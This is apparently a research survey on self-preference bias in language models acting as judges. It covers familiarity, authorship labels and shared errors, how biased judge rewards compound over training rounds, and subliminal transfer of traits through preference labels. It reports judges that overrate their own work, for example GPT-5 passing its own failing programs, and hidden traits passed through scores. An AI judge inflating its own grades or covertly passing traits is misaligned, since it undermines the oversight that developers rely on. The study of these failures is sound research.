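*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) studied self-preference in eight judges using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. It measured how much more often a judge agreed with the voters when its own answer had won than when it had lost. GPT-4 had the largest gap, 52 percentage points: it agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of the votes against them.

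Some of that gap could arise without favoritism. GPT-4's answers won 1,960 of the 2,238 votes in this comparison, so many of its losses may have been close calls or careless votes. In one loss, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. The voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer and GPT-4 preferred its own, though nothing was wrong with either answer.

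The team then tested the explanation on six open models. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared each judge's choices with the voters' in each group. Four of the six judges favored the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, all but two weak models chose in much the same way whether or not the pair included their own answer. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favored low-perplexity text more than people did.

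This is good evidence that familiarity can produce self-preference without the judge recognizing its own text, but it does not explain GPT-4's result. OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate GPT-4's perplexity, so the test left out the model with the largest measured bias.

Familiarity may also explain much of a judge's preference for answers from its own model family. Awuni and colleagues found that the typical perplexity was about 2 for answers from the judge's own family and about 4 for others, where lower perplexity means the judge finds the text more probable. Being from the same family raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35% before they controlled for perplexity and by about 12% afterward, which was still statistically significant. Controlling for a general measure of similarity in style and meaning produced no such drop. The researchers do not treat the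 drop as proof that familiarity causes the preference, since a text's probability may also reflect its quality or other features that the judge responds to.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, help explain how a model can react to its own text and still fail to name the author. They had five models read answers by all five to the same 20 prompts and measured each model's uncertainty about the next token. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was absent in versions not yet trained to act as assistants.

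The researchers traced part of the effect to an internal signal that tracks how surprising the latest token was. When they strengthened this signal, the model became less certain about what came next. They also asked a Llama model whether someone else had inserted the opening words of its reply. It could often tell, but changing the surprise signal did not change its answer. The model's answers about authorship therefore relied on a different mechanism from its automatic reaction to familiar text. A judge that never identifies its own writing when asked could still respond differently to it, although this study did not ask the models to rate quality.

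Familiarity does not fully explain self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues considered only the quarter of programs least surprising to each judge, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48. For simple instructions and medical answers, the ratio in that quarter was close to 1, as the familiarity account predicts. The estimates for less familiar text were too noisy to be conclusive.

A judge's preference for familiar text would affect training even when a policy's responses are compared only with each other, because some are more familiar to the judge than others. Each update would shift the policy toward phrasing to which the judge assigns high probability, and responses would probably become less varied. A judge from another company might have the same effect if it had learned from similar text. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the style of the answers and the data used in a judge's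 later training affect self-preference, which fits this account.

### Being told who wrote it

Panickssery and colleagues also tested whether labels affect a judge's preference by naming the source of each summary, sometimes falsely. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring whichever summary was labeled as their own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

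Chae and colleagues separated labels from writing style with a task in which the models wrote nothing. Each of ten models chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. Each model did this 30 times, for 300 selections in all. The selections still differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The same ten models then scored every selection from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities.

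In the blind round, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most of the other judges also scored Kimi's selections highly. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that accounted for each judge's strictness and the quality of the selections. With all ten judges, the estimated self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06) when they excluded two judges that had given almost everything the same one or two scores.

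Dropping two judges after the fact could look like a way to get the desired answer. But when the researchers kept all ten and let the effect vary by judge, they again found no significant average self-preference. The effect varied widely among judges, so an average near zero can include some that favor their own selections and others that mark them down.

For the labeled round, the team paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one made by the judge and one by another model. The judge then scored each selection three times under the label "your own selection" and three times under "another language model". Selections scored 0.43 points higher when labeled as the judge's own. The true source made a difference of 0.02 points, which was not significant.

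Compared with blind scoring, the "self" label raised scores by about 0.15 points on average across the ten judges, and the "other" label lowered them by about 0.28. Roughly two-thirds of the 0.43-point label effect was therefore a penalty for other models' work rather than a bonus for the judge's own. Six judges raised scores under the "self" label and lowered them under the "other" label. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the changes were +0.30 and −0.34. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labeled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labeled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but more under "other".

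The effect also appeared with written text. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and a separate model rewrote them all in a uniform style. The "self" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24, but it lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Chae and colleagues see their blind result as evidence against the familiarity account, but it is about equally consistent with that account. Each model's selections follow a pattern that should be familiar to it, yet the judges did not favor their own selections. However, all ten models chose from the same 200 sentences, so the wording hardly depended on which model had chosen. Perplexity mostly measures wording, and the preference disappeared once the wording was nearly the same.

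The label account predicts no bias when the judge has no information about authorship, which is the norm for preference data used in training. If a system tells the judge that it wrote every response, the scores all shift by a similar amount and the ranking changes little. The risk is greater when a model compares its own labeled work with that of others, or checks a draft in the conversation where it wrote it. A response can also contain a label. Davidson and colleagues had to remove answers in which a model named itself or its developer, and a policy could learn to include such a phrase if the judge rewarded it.

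### Making the same mistakes

A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own idea of the right answer. Where that idea is wrong, the judge approves answers with the same mistake and rejects correct ones, even if it treats every author alike.

Suppose a judge would answer 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, and approves any answer that matches its own. Two other models, A and B, each answer 60 correctly, including 50 that the judge also gets right. On another 20 questions, the judge and both models are wrong. A gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 15 of them, and B on only 5. The judge would therefore approve 65 of A's answers, 55 of B's and all 100 of its own, even though A and B are equally accurate.

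Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of this kind of similarity, called CAPA. It starts with observed agreement, the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from its own probabilities:

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o),

where the sum runs over the answer options o. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy. If the models give the correct option average probabilities a₁ and a₂, and each question has m options, then

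c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1),

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models with the same accuracies would, and 1 means complete agreement. In the example, with four options per question, expected agreement is 0.42 + 0.04 = 0.46. Model A's observed agreement with the judge is 0.65, which gives a CAPA of 0.35. Model B's is 0.55, which gives 0.17.

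To test whether similarity predicts scores, the team used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam benchmark. They gave each question to 39 models twice, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

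Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, because capable models resemble capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, all still significant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

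Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", after the tendency of human recruiters to prefer applicants who resemble them. The same pattern can arise without the liking for similar models that the term suggests, as in the example with models A and B. The data fit both explanations. They also don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, because researchers have no good way to make a model less similar to a judge without also making it worse.

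Shared errors may also explain the largest self-preference ratio in the coding study by Pombal and colleagues. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, compared with about 2% for programs by unrelated models, a ratio of 20. Strong models tend to fail on problems that are also hard to judge, which accounts for some of the gap. But even on tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed, GPT-5 was 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code by mistake. The misunderstanding that made a model write a faulty program could easily make it miss the fault when checking.

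This account works best where answers are right or wrong. It explains little about choices between equally good pieces of writing, such as the two showerhead answers.

A judge that shares the policy's mistakes would reward them as correct answers during training, and further training would make the policy more confident in them. Conversely, Goel and colleagues found that larger models trained on labels from smaller ones improved more when the two had initially made different mistakes. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the correlation between the models' similarity and the larger model's improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

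They also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore give less protection against shared errors when both models are highly capable.

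### What remains when authorship is hidden

Removing names and other statements about authorship eliminates the label effect but not the other causes. The judges of the medical answers, for example, favored their own work without seeing any names.

A judge could in principle recognize its own work from the text alone, but the evidence that judges knowingly do this is weak. Familiarity and shared errors also affect a judge that sees only the text. Familiarity is the best-supported explanation for preferences between open-ended answers, while shared errors are the more likely cause when a judge passes its own faulty code or wrong exam answers. Rewording an answer can make it less recognizable and less familiar to the judge, but a judge that shares the mistake behind the answer will probably still mark it as correct.

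## How a biased reward changes the model it trains

The common worry about AI feedback is that training on a biased judge's scores strengthens a model's own quirks. The argument has five premises:

1. The judge gives some responses more credit than their quality deserves.
2. The extra credit differs among the responses that training compares.
3. Training makes the overrated responses more likely.
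4. Real differences in quality are too small, or too hard for the judge to see, to outweigh the extra credit.
5. The updated model writes the next round of responses, and may judge them too, so the effect builds up.

Some judges underrate their own work. Among the 20 judges that Yang and colleagues tested on equally good answers, LongCat-Flash-Chat and DeepSeek-V3.2 favored their own work most, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most biased against its own. Training on Claude's choices would therefore tend to push a model away from Claude's style. When a judge overrates its own work, the effect on training depends on which responses it overrates.

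### What training does with extra credit

Training usually maximizes the average reward minus β times the policy's divergence from a reference model π₀. If training runs to completion, the result has an exact formula, which *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), a paper on preventing policies from gaming their rewards, restates:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity that training maximizes equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of the policy from π*. The policy cannot change the first term, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the policy equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

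Training thus scales each response's original probability up or down according to its reward. If one response scores one point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

If the judge adds a fixed bonus b to everything the policy writes, the factor exp(b/β) multiplies the weight of every response and also Z(x), so it cancels. The bonus also cancels in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. As Song explains, GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If the scores are 6, 7 and 8, a one-point bonus raises them to 7, 8 and 9 and the average from 7 to 8, so the update is the same. A judge that overrates all its own text equally would therefore distort a leaderboard but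 do no harm in this kind of training.

The bonus does not always cancel out. If the scale stops at 5, a bonus can lift both a good response and a mediocre one to the top score, erasing the difference between them. If a developer keeps every response above a fixed score, the bonus lets weaker responses pass.

The problem is larger when only some of the candidates get the bonus. Song describes a family of methods that train on fixed collections of responses, often from stronger models, instead of fresh samples from the policy. Suppose such a collection pairs the judge's own text with equally good text from another model, and the judge picks its own 60% of the time. The reward model then scores the judge's style about 0.4 points higher, as in the showerhead example. If a policy starts out using both styles equally, training with β at 1 would lead it to use the judge's style 60% of the time,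 the same rate at which the judge picks it. With β at 0.1, it would use that style 98% of the time.

Rubrics with pass-or-fail criteria create a different imbalance. A judge can give undeserved credit only on criteria that a response fails, so only faulty responses receive it. GPT-5, for example, wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed. If it also passed every working program, the average difference in reward between working and faulty code would shrink from 1 to 0.62. Training on those verdicts would still push the model toward working code, but more slowly, and would reinforce the faults that GPT-5 misses.

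The undeserved credit also varies by judge and by criterion. Pombal and colleagues had 12 judges grade medical answers with HealthBench's rubrics and used a majority vote of five large models as the reference. After correction for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 too high, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly 11 points too high. The two Llama judges, however, were less likely to pass their own failures than those of unrelated models. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy, and it was also stronger on criteria that describe a fault. A model trained on its own grades might therefore get weaker correction for a missed emergency referral than for a factual error.

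Most of the judges are related to at least one of the five large models, so the reference may contain some of the same bias, and the true figures could be higher. Pombal and colleagues did not train any models on these grades. They expect self-preference to make training plateau and degrade sooner, but leave testing this to future work.

### When familiar text earns more

A bonus for familiar wording does not cancel in this way, since it varies from response to response. In the simplest case, the judge is the reference model itself and adds λ log π₀(y | x) to each response's score for quality, where λ sets the size of the bonus. Putting this into the formula gives

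π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + λ/β) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* proves that the bonus has the same effect as lowering the reference model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Lowering the temperature raises the probabilities to a power above 1 and rescales them, which makes common responses more common and rare ones rarer.

Suppose a model answers in two equally good styles, using the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, and λ/β is 0.5. After training, the first style's share is 0.6^1.5 / (0.6^1.5 + 0.4^1.5), or about 65%. Further training with the same judge and reference model does not change this share.

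Developers often train in rounds, though, and may use each new policy as the next reference model. The penalty then limits how far each policy moves from the previous one, not from the original model. With the same judge throughout, each round multiplies the odds in favor of the first style by about 1.22. If each new policy also becomes the judge, the bonus grows as well.

| First style's share | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
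|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and reference frozen | 60% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Only the reference refreshed | 60% | 65% | 69% | 73% |
| Judge and reference refreshed | 60% | 65% | 71% | 80% |

After ten rounds, the first style would account for about 92% of responses with a frozen judge and nearly all of them with a refreshed one. *AlphaPADI* (2026), a paper on generating formulas for trading stocks, derives the general rule behind the middle row. Refreshing the reference model for k rounds has the same effect as one round with k times the reward, so the output becomes less varied as k increases. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* is closer to the bottom row, since the updated model judges the next round.

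These figures are illustrative, and the value of 0.5 is arbitrary. They assume that every round reaches the exact optimum, that the same text is familiar to the judge and the reference model, and that the two styles are equally good. If the second style were better, the judge's quality score would counteract the familiarity bonus. At the start, the first style's bonus is about 0.4λ larger than the second's, so the second style becomes more common if its lead in quality exceeds that. Lowering β does not change this threshold, because it amplifies the effects of the bonus and the quality difference equally. A familiarity bonus therefore matters most where the judge finds little difference in quality, as with the showerhead answers.

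The example also treats each style as a single response. If the first style instead had six wordings, each with a probability of 10%, and the second had only one, the same bonus would raise the second style from 40% to 57%. The bonus strengthens stock phrasing, even when it belongs to a less common style.

A real judge may not reward familiarity in this form at all. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared scores from one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, with the probabilities that a reference model gave the same responses. The correlation was negligible for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Response length may partly explain this, because each extra word lowers a response's total probability, so the reference model gave shorter responses higher probabilities. The test would therefore be poor at detecting a judge that reacts to average probability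 per word, the basis of perplexity. The result is still a reason not to assume that every reward contains a large familiarity bonus.

Sharpening can also be useful. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang and Block, 2024) starts from the observation that models are often better at checking answers than at writing them. A model can therefore use its own verdicts to concentrate probability on answers that it already sometimes produces and rates highly. This adds no new information, but it saves generating many answers and searching for a good one. Sharpening helps when the model rates good answers highly, but if its verdicts reflect a quirk, it makes answers with that quirk more likely.

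Training can concentrate probability on a few responses even when the judge is unbiased. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes rewards that only mark an answer valid or invalid. In theory, the ideal policy keeps the full variety of valid answers. But if the network cannot represent that policy exactly and β is small, training can drift toward repeating a single valid answer. When several answers are equally valid, even a slight bonus for familiar wording could then determine which one the model repeats.

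### Repeated judging without training

The best-known experiments on self-judgment leave the model's weights unchanged. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied self-refinement, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answer, then keeps the new version if it gives that version a better score. The experiments ran for ten rounds with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini and three open models, on translation, sentence writing and mathematics.

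The models scored their own translations by listing the errors and subtracting one point for each minor error and five for each major one, down to a minimum of −25. The researchers defined self-bias as the model's score minus the true score. One graduate student graded 50 Yoruba-to-English translations by each of the three commercial models, before and after refinement. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 points to 14.6, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The student found no measurable improvement in the translations, but a separate automatic measure found that they had become more fluent and easier to understand.

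In one case, the original sentence was about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer did. GPT-4's first translation said that four rats without diabetes had developed it. Both GPT-4 and the human grader gave this translation a score of −11. Two revisions later, the translation still said that "we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now scored it as perfect.

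Some of this growth would appear even with an unbiased judge, because keeping only revisions with higher scores tends to select those the judge has overrated by accident. The same problem affects a second experiment, in which open models wrote up to 32 translations of a sentence and picked the one they rated best. Llama 2 7B's self-bias was 8.8 points with a single translation and 20.9 with 32. Xu and colleagues describe this as self-bias growing in a self-rewarding pipeline, but they tested only the selection step and did not train a model.

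Another of their tests avoids the selection problem. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase translations by an outside system. GPT-4 and Gemini had slightly underrated the original translations. Paraphrasing lowered the quality, but all three models then rated the text more generously relative to its quality. This is better evidence that a model can mistake its own style for an improvement, although the experiment covered only 100 translations.

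Repeated learning from model output may amplify a bias that is already in the model, even without selection by score. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses iterated learning, a theory from research on human culture. In this theory, every learner starts with the same prior, meaning the same initial beliefs about which rule probably lies behind the examples. Each learner combines this prior with examples from the previous learner, picks the most probable rule and uses it to generate examples for the next learner.

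Ren and colleagues prove that after enough generations the learners settle on a single rule, which is at least locally the most probable under the prior. A slight initial preference becomes a certainty, and other good rules disappear. A check between generations can change the outcome by eliminating some rules, so that the learners settle on one the prior favors among those that remain. The proof assumes ideal learners that have identical priors and pass on examples. The researchers acknowledge that it does not directly apply to a model that passes on evaluations, as in self-rewarding.

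The researchers tested the theory with a puzzle in which certain objects turn on a light. The model had to infer each object's role from eight examples. To plant a bias, they named one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. With copying alone, the final rules of one version of GPT-3.5 explained an average of 5.6 of the eight original examples. The average was 6.6 when the model checked its own rules and 7.4 when a program with the correct answers checked them.

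But the planted bias grew stronger under both checks. The share of final rules that had the screen off rose from 80% with copying alone to 95% with self-checking and 100% with the program. The examples fit both rules that had the screen off and rules that didn't, so the program could not reject either kind. An external check can eliminate wrong answers, but the model's initial bias can still determine which of the right answers it gives. The same problem arises with the two equally good styles.

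### Training over several rounds

Ren and colleagues also ran one experiment that changed a model's weights. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters wrote several responses to each prompt, and a separate model ranked them by helpfulness. The researchers trained the Llama model on the best and worst responses with DPO and repeated the process. AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, and the model's answers became much longer than those of a model trained with ordinary RLHF. When the researchers told the judge that it preferred concise answers, length grew more slowly and the responses stayed about as helpful. A stronger version of the instruction made them less helpful. GPT-4 graded helpfulness and may have had some of the same preference for length.

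In this experiment, a judge's bias grew in the policy through real preference training. The bias was already known, which made it easy to find and counteract. The judge was not the model being trained, so the experiment did not involve self-preference.

A model's judgments can also prevent decline. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on machine-written text for ten generations. Each generation started from the original model but learned from 50,000 passages written by the previous generation. The researchers measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical forms. Without a filter, this consistency rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

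Discarding the 30% of passages that a larger Llama model scored lowest prevented the decline, while discarding 30% at random did not. The model scored passages on tasks such as whether a reader could recover the facts from the text. A judge from a different model family gave similar results, so a preference for its own family does not explain the benefit. The judge's task probably mattered, because testing whether a passage communicates its content leaves less room for taste than asking which passage is better.

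Published results on self-judged rewards mostly concern performance. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses Meta-Rewarding, an extension of Self-Rewarding Language Models in which the model also judges its own judgments and trains on the results. Models trained this way agreed more with GPT-4 and human judgments than models trained with the original method. Improvement slowed in later rounds, and the survey suggests this was probably because the model's responses had moved too far from human-written ones. The slowdown is consistent with the argument about self-reinforcement, but also with ordinary diminishing returns.

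### Traits that pass through scores and labels

In the experiments so far, the judge rewarded something visible, such as length. More troublingly, a judge might also pass on traits through text unrelated to them. The idea comes from work by Cloud and colleagues (2025) on "subliminal learning", which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and challenges. In the original experiments, a model instructed to love cats continued sequences of random numbers. A second model trained on those numbers then named cats as its favorite animal more often, although the data did not mention animals.

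Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of weights added to a frozen model, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One Qwen model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training and 50.4% afterward, but the trained model's rate fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction used in training.

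In subliminal learning, the biased model writes the training data, whereas a judge often only chooses between two responses. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether such choices are enough to pass on a bias. A neutral Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and a copy instructed to love a certain animal supplied the preference labels. After training on the labels, the neutral model favored that animal more than a control did. Swapping the labels had the opposite effect, and a second round strengthened the shift in some cases.

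The researchers calculated how much more probable each sequence was under the animal-loving instruction than under a neutral one, and labeled the sequences with the largest and smallest differences. The labels therefore carried an unusually pure signal of the instruction's effect, whereas an ordinary judge's labels would mostly reflect other things.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed that advantage by using the judge's full score as the reward in standard GRPO training. The students, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. Each student's judge was its own original model, given a preference for one animal through an instruction or fine-tuning. The judge's score was the log-probability it gave the student's list, so the reward measured only how familiar the list was to the judge.

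All such training moves a model toward typical output, whichever animal the judge prefers. To isolate the effect of the judge's preference, Kim and Choi compared pairs of runs that differed only in the judge's animal. They tested 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of text and pair of animals, and excluded two because the text failed a validity check. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference clearly shifted toward its judge's animal. The shift disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges.

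The shifts were small. A score of 0.035 on the researchers' scale means that the relative probability of the two animals' names differs by about 7% between the runs, and in several successful cases the student's sampled answers hardly changed. Judges passed on the bias by favoring surface features, namely invented words that shared letters with their animal's name and, in number lists, larger or smaller numbers. Judges told to hate the animal mostly kept their bias about numbers, so much of what passed to the student came from the animal's name being in the instructions and had little to do with the judge's attitude. The same method also worked for more important traits, with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers changing how the students answered.

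Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of the other model family, even though those judges also changed the students. Other studies suggest that using a judge from another family does not reliably prevent transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that when a model selects existing preference pairs according to a hidden instruction, the resulting trait can pass to students built on different models.

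Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, also found that bias can transfer between model families. They first trained Llama models, the teachers, to side with one demographic group or another on survey questions. They then trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the teachers' answers to 5,000 questions from a standard test, such as grade-school mathematics. For every combination of teacher, test and student, the students leaned toward their teacher's group on the survey questions, though the transfer was weakest for Qwen. These teachers supplied whole answers, which carry far more information than a judge's scores.

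None of these experiments tests the whole argument. A full test would train a capable assistant for several rounds on its own judgments and a copy on an outside judge's, then measure unwarranted self-preference and human-rated quality after each round. In full training runs, a judge's preference for length has grown in a policy, and small models have picked up a judge's traits from its scores alone. The claim that self-preference also compounds over rounds is still an inference. Feng, one of the researchers behind the self-recognition experiments, also says in the slide presentation *Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* that the feedback loop of training can amplify self-preference, but gives no data for this.

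### What works against the bias

External checks have the best evidence behind them. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini feedback from a system that could see a correct translation, all three models' translations improved over the rounds, and self-bias was much lower than with self-feedback. In the diabetes example, GPT-4 produced a nearly correct sentence about four-month-old mice after two revisions. The feedback had only marked the errors, so GPT-4 evidently knew how to fix them. However, most open-ended requests have no correct answer for a checker to consult, and the screen experiment shows that a check does not remove biases that are compatible with it.

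Fresh human judgments can influence style, but a few may not be enough to offset the judge's bias. Suppose people with no preference between two styles replace the AI judge on half the comparisons, and the judge picks its own style 60% of the time on the rest. That style then wins 55% of all comparisons. With β at 0.1, a policy that began with an even split would still end up using it 88% of the time, compared with 98% without the human labels. Human labels can also reduce variety because, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), human annotators systematically prefer familiar, typical text.

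The training method also affects how well new data corrects a bias. Liu and colleagues took models that leaned toward one political party and trained them on a balanced set of opinions. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers brought even the most one-sided models back to roughly equal agreement with both parties. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they started, and it needed a clear majority of opinions from the other side to correct an extreme lean. A developer who discovers a quirk late may therefore need human-written examples as well as human comparisons.

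Diverse prompts are the weakest safeguard. The formula for the trained policy applies to each prompt separately, so adding prompts does not remove the bonus from any of them. More variety should help when a habit scores well on some prompts and badly on others, because one set of weights has to handle them all. But a habit such as a stock opening phrase could score slightly better on every prompt. Liu and colleagues found that mixing general tasks into one-sided opinion data did not stop the models from exaggerating the imbalance.

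Variety among the responses to a single prompt is probably more useful. In the two-style example, about 2% of groups of eight samples contain only the first style at the start, and about 16% do after three rounds with a refreshed judge and reference. A group with only the first style gives the optimizer no information about whether the second style is better, even if a human or a program replaces the judge. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on increasing the variety of model output, describes the end of this process, when the samples have collapsed into versions of the same solution, the rewards only compare those versions, and improvement stalls.

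Developers can watch for collapse without knowing which quirk is responsible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends tracking the randomness of the responses, the share of distinct phrases and the spread of the rewards, and treats a simultaneous fall in all three as a sign of collapse. Some methods intervene directly. DivPO, which Song describes, keeps rare responses in the training data when their quality is high, but it still needs a judge to decide which ones are good.

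## A shared taste for AI-written text and drift from human standards

A developer who worries that a model rewards its own habits can use a judge from another company. But if models from many companies favor the same kind of text, the new judge will reward much the same habits.

### Products, papers and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models prefer items described by another model. They collected human-written texts for 109 products from an online shop (the sellers' descriptions), 100 research papers (the abstracts) and 250 films (Wikipedia plot summaries). GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B then wrote competing versions. For products, the models worked from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the seller's description, without the sales talk. For papers, they read everything except the abstract and had to roughly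 match its length, because their abstracts otherwise ran two to three times as long. For films, they got only the title and year.

Each of the same five models then saw the human text and an AI text about the same item, with no indication of who wrote which, and had to recommend one product, pick one paper for a literature review or choose one film to buy. Thirteen research assistants, six for each dataset, also chose blind, but only between human texts and those by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They could also say they had no preference.

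| AI-written text | People chose it | Models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4, papers | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4, films | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5, papers | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5, films | 57% | 56% |

The 89% is an average over the five models, whose rates ranged from 77% to 95%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fitted to the models' choices would score GPT-4's product descriptions about 2.1 points above the sellers' own. One fitted to the assistants' choices would score them about 0.6 points below, so the two sets of labels would train a policy in opposite directions. The gaps for papers and films were much smaller, and there was no gap for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

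Many choices also depended on the order of the texts. Llama picked the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 picked the first film just as often. Because the researchers showed every pair in both orders, this habit can make a preference for AI text look weaker but can't create one. Suppose a model takes the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. Overall, it would pick the AI text only 58% of the time. Żatuchin later rebuilt the results from the study's public records and found that order alone typically decided about 40% of the items in the runs that recorded positions.

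The human comparison is the weakest part of the study. It used thirteen assistants from an online job board, who don't represent shoppers or scientists, and the researchers call it preliminary. The counting method may also matter. The preprint, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), kept "no preference" answers in the total, which lowers the share of people choosing the AI text. If the published figures do the same, and about as many people had no preference, excluding those answers would raise the 36% for products only to about 39%. The product result is more solid than the result for papers, where the same change would shrink GPT-4's gap from 17 points to about 11 and GPT-3.5's from 11 to about 3.

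### Bias or better writing?

*Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025), a letter to the same journal, argued that the models might be reacting to style rather than to the writer's identity, since nobody told them who wrote each text. The human texts might also be less polished, especially if amateurs wrote them, and some of the preference would then reflect real quality. And if developers train models to communicate effectively, a preference for AI-written text may not be a prejudice.

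*Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) responded that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that scientists put a lot of work into abstracts. The researchers had asked people to choose between the texts because the AI versions might be better, and they counted as bias only the amount by which the models' preference for AI text exceeded the human one. They argued that "effective" has no clear meaning without a human audience, since the risk they were studying was text that works better on other AI systems than on people. They largely conceded the point about style, but a buyer who treats prose style as evidence of a better product is still making a mistake.

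That last argument doesn't depend on the thirteen assistants. Both texts describe the same item, so a judge who ignored style would pick each about half the time. For GPT-4's product descriptions, the models were 39 points away from an even split. The people were 14 points away in the other direction, so they also reacted to style, but less strongly.

The argument depends on both texts containing equally useful facts. This is plausible for products, where the models worked from features taken from the sellers' own descriptions. It is less plausible for films, where the models wrote from memory and one summary could contain more useful facts than the other. Papers are a special case because, as the preprint notes, an abstract's style is also a sample of the paper's style. The preprint called its result for papers inconclusive because the assistants' choices did not rule out that models write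 better abstracts than people do.

### AI text in general, not the judge's own

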